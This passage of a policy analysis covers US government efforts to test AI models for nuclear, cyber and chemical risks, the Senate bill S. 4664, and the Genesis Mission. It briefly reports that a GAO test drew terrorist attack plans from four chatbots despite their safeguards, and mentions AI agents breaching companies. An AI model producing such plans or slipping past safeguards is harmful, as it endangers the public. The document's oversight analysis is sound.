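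The false-alarm rate matters because real weapons questions are rare. If 100 out of a million conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning, the classifier would catch about 95 of them. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a hundred would be right. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half the flags would be right.

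The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic put it into use. It flagged conversations that were only about current news of nuclear weapons in the Middle East. A second system, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This was a fairer test than the artificial prompts because the red-teamers had not written theirs for the classifier, but Anthropic gives no numbers for it.

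Anthropic called the classifier experimental when it announced it in August 2025, and applied it to only part of Claude's traffic. If the classifier ran on half the traffic, it would catch fewer than half of the concerning conversations. It also cannot protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone who downloads the model can run it without the classifier.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, raised a more basic objection in *Wired* that autumn. She argued that if Claude had never seen nuclear secrets in training, there was little for a classifier to protect, and she called the project security theater. Her premise may well be right, but a model can also combine public facts, as Livermore's physicists did, into something its training data did not contain. Only someone who knows the secrets can check whether it has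 done so. Khlaaf's argument is therefore a stronger case against the classifier than against the red-teaming.

### Other companies

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could set up similar safeguards with the NNSA.

OpenAI's December 2024 safety report on its o1 model included tests of nuclear and radiological knowledge, but only with unclassified material. OpenAI acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess some steps in weapons development, and that a full evaluation would need the Energy Department's help.

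OpenAI had already started working with Los Alamos on biological risks. It announced that project on 10 July 2024, the day Manchin and Murkowski introduced their bill. The researchers planned to measure how much a model helps experts and novices with ordinary laboratory tasks such as growing cells. These tasks were harmless stand-ins for weapons work, so the researchers could run the tests without classified material.

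### The arrangements outside the bill

The NNSA could do this work under its general research powers with a willing company, so it needed no new law. In the autumn of 2024, the Biden administration made three arrangements that gave the work more structure.

The first was an agreement between the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. The institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models, and the Energy Department had the nuclear experts and classified computers. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in September that the two sides were still drafting a memorandum of understanding. They announced the signed memorandum that autumn. It covered joint research and testing, including classified tests for chemical and biological risks. Such a memorandum makes cooperation easier, but it provides no money, and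 either side can let it lapse.

President Biden's National Security Memorandum on AI, of 24 October 2024, was much more specific about testing AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. It gave the department, acting mainly through the NNSA, 120 days to seek to develop the ability to run these tests quickly and systematically. The department was to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also had to develop automated tests, a way for experts to question models directly, and the legal and technical means to bring in companies' models quickly and securely. It was then to evaluate at least two frontier models, each within 30 days of receiving it, and report to the president.

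The 120 days ended on 21 February 2025, a month after President Trump took office. On his first day he had ordered his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which ones to rescind. A president can withdraw such a memorandum without announcing it, so people outside the government can't safely assume that this one is still in force. It is still useful as an unusually detailed public description of what a program to test AI models for nuclear risks needs.

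The third arrangement was Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce the AI Safety Institute set up in November 2024. This one clearly survived the change of administration, and the institute, now called CAISI, still convenes it. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* described the taskforce as a group of experts from across the government who regularly give feedback on evaluations.

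### Classified testing in 2026

Companies that want the government to test their models now usually go through CAISI, which the commerce secretary has made the industry's main contact for testing commercial AI. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests before a model's release and support testing in classified environments. NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none.

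Evaluators from other agencies can take part, so the NNSA can contribute its nuclear experts while CAISI deals with the company. But the announcement does not mention the NNSA or divide the 40 evaluations by subject, so it is unclear how many tested nuclear knowledge. The Energy Department's website still listed adversarial testing against nuclear threats in November 2026. The two agencies probably still work together on nuclear tests, but how often is not public.

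The government has been more explicit about testing models for hacking ability. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a classified process to measure models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order requires protections for companies' intellectual property, including against theft by insiders, and bars the use of this process to create a compulsory license.

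The order does not name the Energy Department, but the agencies in charge can coordinate with others where appropriate, so the department could be asked to help with a test of an attack on the power grid. The order does not cover nuclear knowledge, and it creates no regular test of such knowledge and no threshold for one.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House had finalized the voluntary framework by early August, weeks after AI agents breached companies. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was also working with companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticized its strategy as "ad-hoc".

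The White House Accord of September 2026 does little to change the laboratories' position. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which are tasks for the companies and their auditors rather than government scientists. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes it as an arrangement in which the companies are to press ahead and police themselves. An auditor could check whether a company had arranged a test of its model's nuclear knowledge and acted on the result, but could not repeat the test without access to Restricted Data. The laboratories might still be involved if a company or an auditor asked for their help.

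### What S. 4664 would have added

The bill as reported in the Senate called for classified computing systems and AI platforms in facilities that the department owns. The bill's research on AI risks was to include classified data platforms, where cleared staff at different laboratories could presumably have shared test questions and results. The committee also added risks from datasets to the list of AI risks in section 4(c), which would have let the department examine a collection of nuclear documents before anyone trained a model on it.

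No provision expressly requires the department to run classified tests on commercial models. The first two risks in section 4(c) concern classified information and nuclear-weapons information, and the secretary could hardly have evaluated them without some classified testing. But the secretary could have limited that testing to models the department had built or downloaded.

The October 2024 memorandum set stricter testing requirements than the bill. It required tests with Restricted Data, set a minimum number of models to test and limited the time for each evaluation. It also addressed the transfer of companies' models to government facilities, which the bill covers only through the secretary's general duties to seek partnerships and protect information.

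The bill's advantage was that a new president could not have canceled it, so the duty to evaluate AI risks would have continued after January 2025. Congress would have received a yearly report on the findings, and the report could have included a classified annex for members and staff with the right clearances. The NNSA's budget requests for classified test facilities would also have had a basis in law.

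Neither text would have solved the practical problems. The bill does not provide clearances for company engineers, set a time limit for classification reviews, or specify how much the NNSA should tell a company whose model does badly in testing. Officials could have settled these questions later, and some are probably too detailed for a statute. But they largely determine whether a company can get a useful answer before it releases its model.

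### Checking results that nobody can see

Outsiders cannot check whether the NNSA asked sensible questions or graded the answers well, and the company is also poorly placed to do so. If the graders exaggerate the danger, the company cannot see the evidence it would need to disagree, and if they miss something, it has little reason to complain. A company can also truthfully advertise that the NNSA tested its model without anyone learning how the model did. The figures Anthropic published measure how well the classifier sorts prompts, not how much Claude knows about weapons.

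Mingyan Liu makes a related criticism of the NSA's cyber tests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, so nobody outside has the means to catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the tests, because they have cleared staff and secure buildings and don't depend on AI developers for money. Liu accepts that another reviewer would add time and cost.

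The Energy Department could do something similar for nuclear tests fairly easily, because its weapons laboratories already review one another's work on warheads. For example, Los Alamos could run and grade a test, and Livermore could grade the same transcripts without seeing Los Alamos's scores. A large difference between the two sets of scores would show that the grading was unreliable. This would be better at catching mistakes than at catching bias, since both laboratories work for the NNSA.

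The department could also publish more without revealing anything about weapons. It could report how many models it tested, when it tested them, whether the companies had removed the safeguards, and whether any company changed its model as a result. CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is a start, but the public can learn very little from one number for all subjects and companies.

Other parts of the government already report on named models. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026), published in November 2026, describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress. Its investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four. Because the results are public, members of Congress and customers can ask these companies what went wrong, which they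 cannot do after a secret test, even one with a worse result.

### How far nuclear expertise goes

The NNSA's knowledge is less useful for dangers where the important information is already public. Much of the science behind chemical and biological weapons is in ordinary journals, and the harder part is often the practical skill of making and handling the material. Private companies can build useful tests for these subjects. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the company Scale had produced a test of chemistry risks called DualChem to help government agencies. (CAISSI is apparently a new name for CAISI.)

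A high score on a nuclear test also means something different from a high score on a hacking test. A model cannot supply plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard for a terrorist group to get, so good design advice alone does not give the group a bomb. The advice would be more dangerous in the hands of a government that had the material but lacked experienced designers. Hacking requires no such scarce material, and a capable model can carry out much of an attack itself. The department could therefore find no dangerous nuclear knowledge in a model and still know little about whether the model is safe to release.

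## How the Energy committee's jurisdiction shaped the bill

S. 4664 imposes no duties on AI companies and does not mention the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the home of the AI Safety Institute. Both omissions fit the Senate's division of work, because those subjects belong to a committee that Manchin did not chair.

### One bill, one committee

The Senate normally sends a bill to a single committee. The presiding officer formally chooses the committee, but in practice the Senate's parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes most of these choices. The bill goes to the committee responsible for its "predominant" subject, which is generally the one it covers at greatest length (Oleszek 2021, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*). Bills with revenue provisions are an exception and go to the Finance Committee, however short those provisions are. Because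 the whole bill goes to one committee, that committee can receive material that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

Senate Rule XXV lists the subjects each committee handles. The lists in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* do not mention artificial intelligence, but three committees could claim jurisdiction over some part of the Energy Department's AI work.

| Committee | Subject in Rule XXV | Part of the government's AI work |
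|---|---|---|
| Energy and Natural Resources | "Energy research and development" | The department's civilian laboratories |
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | "Science, engineering, and technology research and development and policy"; "Standards and measurement" | General AI policy and NIST |
| Armed Services | "National security aspects of nuclear energy" | The weapons laboratories |

S. 4664 went to Manchin's Energy committee on the day he introduced it because it mainly concerns agencies under that committee's jurisdiction. Its official title says it is about using AI "to support the missions of the Department of Energy", and nearly every duty in it falls on the energy secretary. The only other agency with a major duty is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and also comes under the Energy committee. The Commerce committee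 has the best claim to bills on AI research in general.

The weapons laboratories fit less naturally within the Energy committee's jurisdiction. It covers the department except for the NNSA, which Armed Services oversees, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee*. The bill could still include the NNSA in its definition of the department because weapons work was not the bill's main subject. Manchin's seat on Armed Services may also have helped.

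A bill that gives duties to the energy secretary won't necessarily go to the Energy committee. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also gave the secretary duties, but it went to the Commerce committee, presumably because it was mainly about what AI companies would have to do. If Manchin and Murkowski had required developers to submit their models, they would have risked losing their bill to a committee on which neither of them sat.

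The senators could have put a sentence or two about NIST in the introduced text, because that would not have changed the bill's main subject. Adding it in committee would have been riskier. Under Rule XV, any senator can object to a committee amendment that contains "any significant matter not within the jurisdiction" of that committee. Oleszek notes that senators have rarely used the rule, but the possibility of an objection can affect what a committee sends to the floor. The Senate adopted the rule in 1977 to stop committees from expanding their territory. A committee could do this by writing a provision outside its field into law, because it would probably then receive later bills to change that provision.

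Two committees can share a bill if every senator consents, or if the majority and minority leaders jointly propose the arrangement. As of 2021, the leaders had apparently never done so.

The commerce committee also had its own bill for NIST. In April 2024 its chair, Maria Cantwell of Washington, and three other senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the AI Safety Institute into law. The committee approved it on 31 July. Cantwell and John Hickenlooper of Colorado, another of the bill's sponsors, also sat on the Energy committee. If Manchin had given NIST instructions in his own bill, he would have interfered with a bill that two members of his committee were trying to pass.

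The Energy committee handled quantum computing the same way. NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF) take part in the national quantum program, but the quantum bill that Manchin's committee considered alongside S. 4664 would have renewed only the Energy Department's share.

The AI bill would have strengthened the Department of Energy, but it could not have made the department the center of federal AI policy, because it gave no orders to the other agencies that work on AI. Two days of press coverage in July 2024 presented the bill as something larger. Axios' *Manchin's new AI research bill* (2024) reported that it would "solidify DOE at the center of the federal AI universe".

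The Senate's jurisdiction rules may not be the reason the bill doesn't regulate AI companies. The sponsors publicly argued for the bill as a way to compete with China and make good use of the laboratories, and they might have left the companies alone anyway. Jurisdiction better explains the absence of NIST, because a House committee responsible for both NIST and the laboratories wrote a very similar bill that included NIST.

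### The House version

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology has jurisdiction over energy research, the department's nonmilitary laboratories, NIST and the NSF. On 18 September 2024 two of its members, Brandon Williams, a New York Republican, and Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, introduced H.R. 9671. FedScoop reported that it bore "some resemblance" to the Senate bill. The two bills' passages on training data, shared resources and partnerships with companies are nearly identical.

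The House bill involves NIST in three ways. The energy secretary would have to align the department's rules on AI risk with NIST's risk management framework, and its rules on sharing data with NIST's guidelines. The secretary would also have to consult the director of NIST and four other officials on the list of AI risks. The Senate bill names the same four officials, but includes the commerce secretary instead of the director of NIST.

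The House bill would also require the department to avoid "unnecessary duplication" of the NSF's shared AI resources and to coordinate with the NSF director on training researchers. It calls for the department to support at least two institutes in an existing NSF-led national network, instead of the new centers in the Senate bill.

H.R. 9671 would have authorized $300 million a year for fiscal years 2025 to 2030, or $1.8 billion in total. The annual amount was an eighth of that in the introduced Senate text, but about 15% more than existing law authorized for the department's AI program in 2025. The House bill would have allowed, but not required, the secretary to hire and train researchers, and it set no minimum number.

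The House bill is more specific in a few places. It calls for at least one testbed for data centers that use less electricity or can adjust their use to suit the grid. It also requires the strategic plan to be sent to Congress within a year, while the Senate bill does not require sending it at all. The House text assigns this task to "the Director", a title it does not define, but the drafters presumably meant the secretary.

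H.R. 9671 contains no instruction to FERC. Jurisdiction could explain this too, because a different House committee, Energy and Commerce, oversees electricity regulation. That committee would also have had a strong claim to any bill that regulated AI companies, so the House bill can't show whether the Senate sponsors would have regulated those companies if they had been free to.

The Science committee amended H.R. 9671 and approved it by voice vote on 25 September, a week after its introduction. The U.S. Congress record of the bill shows no later action. Williams lost his seat in November and became head of the NNSA a year later. His bill had not included the NNSA, which is part of the department, in its list of offices to coordinate.

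### Permits, power plants and data centers

The Energy committee has jurisdiction over mining, public lands, oil, gas and electricity. Sections 5, 6 and 7 of S. 4664 connect AI to these subjects, and none of these sections has its own funding.

Section 5 would have given the secretary 180 days to start a program that uses AI to improve federal permitting for energy projects, including mines for critical materials. Before an agency approves a large project, it usually has to study the environmental effects, and the documents can run to thousands of pages. The program would have extracted data from old reviews, including past findings about the same area and measures that had reduced damage at similar projects. It would also have built tools for new reviews, such as a language model that turns maps and tables of affected resources into a rough draft for an official to edit, and software that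 checks whether an application is complete.

The most ambitious part involves categorical exclusions, which are classes of projects that normally need no detailed study because they have little environmental effect. AI would have searched past decisions for evidence to support "more flexible and effective" exclusions. For example, if hundreds of reviews of small geothermal test wells had found no serious harm, an agency might have been able to exempt such wells from detailed study. The agency would still have had to make that decision under existing law. Section 5 would not have changed environmental law, which is mostly under another Senate committee's jurisdiction.

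Norman (2024) reported in *Senate bill would boost DOE's work on artificial intelligence* that the bill would streamline permits for AI projects. The permitting section, Section 5, covers energy projects, so a data center would benefit mainly through the power plant that supplied it. The section also mattered to Senator Lisa Murkowski, whose office quoted her on streamlining permits for large energy and mineral projects, which are important to Alaska's economy.

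The department had already begun this work. Fu told the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources about a pilot project with the 13 agencies on the federal permitting council. The department had converted millions of pages of environmental documents into a form that AI can use. The committee's November amendments would have required the secretary to give other agencies the program's code, its training data and the documents behind the data. This was sensible because the Interior Department and the Forest Service, not the Energy Department, decide on most projects on public land. But the bill doesn't require anyone to check the tools' accuracy, and an invented finding in an environmental review could give a project's opponents grounds to sue.

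Section 6 deals with the wait to connect new power plants to the grid. Manchin told the hearing that 2.6 million megawatts of generation was waiting an average of five years. That is about twice the capacity of all existing American power plants, although many of the proposed plants will never be built. Before a plant connects, the grid operator simulates its effect on the network and works out which lines and equipment need upgrading. When a developer withdraws, the operator may have to redo the studies for other projects that depended on the same upgrades. Faster software could shorten these studies a good deal, but not the time needed to build new lines.

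The bill would have required FERC to begin, but not finish, revising its standard connection procedures for large generators within 18 months. The revised rules would have required transmission companies to share and use the best methods for managing the connection queue with AI or other automation, "as appropriate". These companies are the only private businesses that would have faced a new regulatory duty as a result of the bill. The section covers only requests to connect to the grid, although Defense One's *Senators seek to advance AI capabilities at national labs* (2024) described it as bringing AI into the management of the grid. FERC could have begun this rulemaking without the bill, and in 2023 it had already rewritten the same procedures so that operators study projects in groups.

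Section 6 would not have directly helped a data center waiting for a connection, because a data center uses power instead of generating it. At the hearing, Kaushik cited a report that large new data centers in Virginia faced a wait of about seven years.

Section 7 would have given the secretary a year to report to Congress on data centers' growing demand for power and the risks to energy and national security. The report would also have recommended ways to save energy and to keep data centers from moving abroad. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory was already doing much of the factual work. Its December 2024 study estimated that data centers used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Congress had these central figures before the bill lapsed, though the study did not cover all the security and policy questions in section 7.

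The committee added one of those questions, whether someone could manipulate data centers to disrupt the power supply. Grid operators have to keep supply and demand in balance, so a sudden drop in demand can cause trouble as well as a sudden rise. On 10 July 2024, the day the senators introduced the bill, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power, and the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand within moments. Nobody had attacked the grid, and operators kept it stable, but an attacker who could cause a larger drop might do real damage.

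### The hearing and the National Science Foundation

The Energy committee's only hearing on the bill, on 12 September 2024, also covered the quantum bill and a cybersecurity bill. Fu, Kaushik and Gleason testified. A fourth planned witness, the former Los Alamos director Charles McMillan, had died in a car accident the week before. He had come out of retirement to help the department with its AI plans.

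Manchin opened with a chart of each country's share of well-regarded AI research papers, which put China at 37% and the United States at 13%. He told the committee it showed "how far we are behind", though the chart did not measure the quality of either country's AI systems. Kaushik, who warned repeatedly about Chinese competition, later said that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" on the most advanced models.

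The CHIPS and Science Act had expanded the NSF's role in technology, and Manchin first asked whether it had directed money toward recreating what the Energy Department's laboratories already did. He said he didn't want "to reinvent the wheel."

All three witnesses told Manchin that the NSF and the department complemented each other. Fu said that the NSF trains people and funds researchers across the country, while the department builds large facilities and assembles big teams to solve particular problems. When Manchin pressed her on whether the department could do more if it got the money instead, she again called the two roles complementary. Gleason said the NSF's job is to give students and universities access to computing, and the laboratories' job is to provide the most advanced machines. Kaushik said the NSF concentrates on basic research without near-term uses, while the department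 pursues ambitious goals and does national-security work.

"Sounds like you all are doing better than we are at working together," Manchin replied. He was apparently not entirely satisfied, as he returned to the subject at the end of the hearing and told the witnesses that they need not feel "muffled". The witnesses' answers were plausible but not very strong evidence. Fu worked for the department and Gleason for one of its laboratories, and nobody from the NSF testified. Fu also had little to gain from publicly criticizing another agency in the same administration.

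Manchin could not have done much about the overlap. Under a 1988 agreement that Oleszek describes, bills on the NSF's programs go first to the Senate's health and education committee and then to Commerce. The Energy committee could expand the department's AI program, but it could not redirect the NSF's. S. 4664 doesn't mention the NSF, and its only general provision addressing Manchin's concern is the committee's instruction to consider using existing public and private resources. The House bill dealt with the overlap directly.

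Senator Angus King of Maine asked a similar question about quantum computing, citing "competing jurisdictions" as the cause of possible duplication. Fu assured him there was no duplication.

### Supporters and critics

At least three of the five hardware companies that signed the letter supporting the bill had a direct interest in the laboratories' computers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. AMD supplied the processors for Frontier and El Capitan, and Intel supplied those for Aurora. Arm and Micron were less directly involved in the sales. Arm licenses designs to chipmakers, including Nvidia, which used them in processors for the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado. Micron makes memory chips that go into other companies' products.

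Nvidia, which has since won a large part of the laboratories' AI business, did not sign the letter, and neither did any of the leading developers of AI models. The companies that did sign wrote when the bill still authorized $12 billion, so their letter is not evidence that they would have supported the later version as strongly.

The other endorsement Manchin mentioned came from the Energy Sciences Coalition, an alliance of universities, scientific societies, companies and other groups that campaigns for funding for the department's Office of Science. Its members had good reason to know what the laboratories could do, but many also stood to gain from the money.

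No senator or witness spoke against the bill at the hearing. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, made the sharpest criticism, which was about security at the department's laboratories. He said the department had "failed to take the China threat seriously", and complained that it had classified an outside study of its counterintelligence work after receiving an unclassified version. His complaint had some bearing on the bill because a larger AI program would have given foreign spies more to steal.

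The bill also had few active supporters in the Senate. Murkowski was its only co-sponsor, according to the Senate bill's tracking page.

### The rules on foreign visitors

In November the committee responded to Barrasso's concern by adding section 9, on foreign visitors to the laboratories. According to the section's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

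The section applies to visitors from countries that the intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment treats as direct threats to national security, chiefly China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department's counterintelligence director would set a policy for assessing the risk from these visitors, and would have to warn a laboratory about any who seemed to be a risk and suggest precautions where appropriate. The laboratory could still admit the visitor, but every three months the secretary would have to tell Congress how many of these visitors each laboratory had admitted and how often it had gone against the director's advice.

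Section 9 is not specifically about AI, and it did not originate with the Energy committee. A section with the same title already appears in a July 2024 intelligence bill printed in the Congressional Record (2024). The findings in section 9 also begin with "The Senate finds", while those at the start of S. 4664 begin with "Congress finds", so the drafters probably copied the section from elsewhere. Section 9's reports would go to 14 congressional committees.

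Section 9 was the part of the amendment most open to an objection under Rule XV because it concerned counterintelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee can also ask to review another committee's bill if the bill deals with intelligence. Neither an objection nor a review request was likely. Manchin said at the hearing that he and Barrasso had already worked out a compromise on laboratory security with the Intelligence Committee. He called it "a scalpel approach" that would let the laboratories keep working with foreign scientists.

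He expected the compromise to pass in the annual defense bill, and it did. President Biden signed the defense act on 23 December 2024, and the statutory notes published by CounselStack list a section of the act with the same title as section 9. AIP reported that a broader proposal by Senator Marco Rubio to restrict access at all the laboratories was dropped during negotiations. The final act did, however, update the screening of foreign visitors at all 17. The first part of S. 4664 to become law therefore came from another committee and had no connection with FASST.

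### The vote and the end of the Congress

Manchin apparently meant to hold the committee's vote in September. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Opening Statement* (2024), which he prepared for a 26 September meeting, is almost the same as the one he gave on 19 November. By then, the Republicans had won control of the next Senate, and about six weeks of the Congress remained.

The committee approved 75 measures that day, a record according to its *Energy and Natural Resources Committee Clears Record Amount of Pending Legislation* (2024). Most were about public lands, parks and water. The list in the Congressional Record's *Committee Meetings* (2024) includes ski-area fees, a visitor center at Joshua Tree National Park and the site of a football stadium in Washington. It gives no vote counts. Manchin said he was "particularly proud" of the AI bill.

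He also said he would not let bills that cost the government money advance until there was a way to pay for them. He did not name the bills, but he probably did not mean S. 4664. Such a condition normally applies to bills that spend money directly, like one on the same list that would have given states more of the revenue from offshore energy. S. 4664 only authorized later spending, and by then it no longer included the $12 billion.

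Two days later the bill went onto the Senate's calendar as number 631. Bills are numbered in the order they reach the calendar, but the majority leader decides which ones to bring up. In the last weeks of a Congress, most smaller bills pass only if no senator objects. There was still time for the stadium bill from the same meeting, which passed the Senate on 21 December and became law, but the House had already approved it in February. The AI bill had not passed either chamber, and the House committee had approved a different version. It is not publicly known whether any senator objected to S. 4664 or the leaders never tried to pass it.

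The defense bill was the obvious alternative, since Congress had created the department's existing AI program in an earlier one. But Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024) reported in September that senators did not plan to debate their version on the floor. That removed the usual chance to propose the AI bill as an amendment, so the sponsors would have had to persuade the members of Congress negotiating the final text. At the September hearing, Manchin had discussed the defense bill only as a way to pass the security compromise. No clear public evidence shows that he tried to add FASST to the defense bill, and the final act did not include it.

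S. 4664 had not passed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025, so it lapsed. Manchin, who had not run for re-election, left the Senate the same day. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, took over the committee, according to Ballotpedia's *United States Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*. Bills cannot carry over from one Congress to the next, but some later web pages wrongly describe S. 4664 as still moving through Congress, including a March 2026 update to BABL AI's *U.S. Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance AI Research and Innovation*. To revive the bill, a senator would have to introduce it again under a new number, and the parliamentarian would again have to decide which committee should receive it.

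## What was done without the bill: the 2025 budget law and the Genesis Mission

Six months after S. 4664 lapsed, the Energy committee got a small part of the same plan into law through the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a very large budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. Each title is named after the Senate committee that wrote it, according to the U.S. Congress contents list, and the Energy committee wrote title V under its new chairman, Mike Lee. Most of that title is about oil, gas, coal and public land. The AI provision is section 50404, "Transformational artificial intelligence models", at the end of the energy subtitle.

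### Section 50404 and its $150 million

Section 50404, which AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 50404* (2025) reproduces, covers the data and models parts of FASST. The energy secretary must have the national laboratories work with American companies to clean and organize the department's scientific data for AI. The secretary must also start "seed efforts" to use that data to build "self-improving" models for science and engineering. Scientists are to get the models through an "American science cloud", a system of government, university and private cloud services for sharing data and computing power.

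The law does not define "self-improving". The term could mean a model that proposes an experiment, learns from the result and proposes a better one. It could also mean a model that helps build its own successor, which worries AI safety researchers much more. Section 50404 does not require the department to test either kind for danger.

The section appropriates $150 million. The introduced text of S. 4664 would have authorized 16 times as much every year but appropriated nothing. The $150 million was available immediately, and the department had just under 15 months, until 30 September 2026, to commit it.

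Congress passed the budget law by reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve changes to spending and taxes by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end debate on most bills. Any senator can challenge a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to its policy aim. A section that spends $150 million fits the procedure well, but the reported text of S. 4664 probably would not have, because it assigned many duties and provided almost no money.

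The same law gave the NNSA a separate $115 million to speed up its missions with AI. That money is in the Armed Services Committee's title, so the two sums follow the usual division between civilian and weapons laboratories. Together they total $265 million.

The department decided to carry out section 50404 through a public-private consortium and asked the public for advice on it, according to eCALS's *DOE releases request for information on transformational AI models*. Congress kept the section separate from the AI program it had created in 2021. The U.S. Code's *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Research Program* includes the section as a note to that program, so the department now has two overlapping instructions on AI research.

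### The Genesis Mission order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. The order compares the mission with the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition". Its main task for the energy secretary is to build and run an American Science and Security Platform, which would combine the laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, government datasets, simulation tools, robotic laboratories and foundation models for particular fields of science. The platform would also include AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. An agent might suggest a new alloy, test it in a simulation, and send the recipe to a robotic laboratory.

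The order sets a quick schedule, counted from the day of signing:

- **60 days (23 January 2026):** propose at least 20 scientific and technical challenges to the White House.
- **90 days (22 February):** identify the computing, storage and networks available to the mission, including those of industry partners.
- **120 days (24 March):** choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add data from other agencies, universities and companies.
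- **240 days (22 July):** review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that AI could direct.
- **270 days (21 August):** "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge.

The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, leads the mission overall and coordinates the agencies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for the department's part. The order let Wright name a political appointee to run the mission day to day, and that job went to Darío Gil, the under secretary for science and a former head of research at IBM.

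This arrangement can include more agencies than S. 4664 could have. Senate committee boundaries kept Manchin's committee from legislating on NIST and the National Science Foundation, but they don't limit a president, who directs the whole executive branch. The president could therefore use the order to ask every interested agency to contribute its data and research programs, as long as existing law allowed it.

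Its security provisions protect the platform and its data from theft or misuse by outsiders. The platform must meet the rules on classification, cybersecurity and supply-chain security. The secretary must vet outside users to "the highest standards", enforce export controls, and settle who owns discoveries from AI-directed experiments.

The order has no provision for testing models for dangerous abilities. Its "Evaluation and Reporting" section covers the mission's progress: how many people use the platform, what research it has produced, and which partnerships have worked. If a team trained a model on the platform to design drug molecules, the order would require checks on who used it but not on whether it could also design poisons. The department could still run such a test under its general powers or its arrangements with CAISI.

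### From the first awards to the July summit

The first awards came on 10 December 2025, 16 days after the order, when Gil told the House Science Committee that the department was awarding $320 million, as FedScoop reported. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) lists $30 million for a consortium at Argonne to build self-improving models and $40 million for four laboratories to build the American Science Cloud. Other awards went to AI research in high-energy physics, nuclear science and basic energy science.

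Gil told the committee that AI could make some research 100, 1,000 or even 10,000 times faster. He said that a rival country that achieved this first would be 1,000 times better, not just 10% better. He also said that someone would have to go through the sciences "field by field" to prepare the data, work that also came first in the FASST roadmap.

The department published 26 challenges on 12 February 2026, within the 30 days that the order gave the White House to review the list. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) describes one project that would digitize eight decades of nuclear research and another that would use AI to make planning and operating decisions for the electric grid 20 to 100 times faster. Those decisions include grid connections, so the mission took up some of the work in section 6 of S. 4664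 without new federal rules. The speedup is a target, and the announcement does not explain how the department arrived at it.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that the challenges came largely from projects already under way at the laboratories. It thought 26 were too many, since the Manhattan Project had only one goal. The call for research proposals that followed listed 21 priority areas, which only partly matched the 26 challenges. IFP advised the department to pick a handful of goals that it could measure and explain to the public. One challenge already had such goals, which were to build nuclear reactors twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half.

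The call offered about $294 million and still drew more than 5,000 proposals. Gil told Axios that this was about two and a half times the department's previous record (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026). That week the department also agreed to a $1 billion information-sharing partnership with Japan.

At a summit on 22 July 2026, the department announced that it had chosen 278 projects, or about one proposal in 18. If it spends the full $294 million, the average award will be just over $1 million. Award sizes vary widely because the call had a separate phase for large teams, which had to include a national laboratory, a company and a university or other nonprofit.

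At the summit, Kratsios announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The program had begun in the Energy Department, but more than 15 agencies would now contribute, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), and the list of challenges now included childhood cancer, veterans' health, bridges and roads, and data from space telescopes. The NNSA and the Defense Department would use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon parts.

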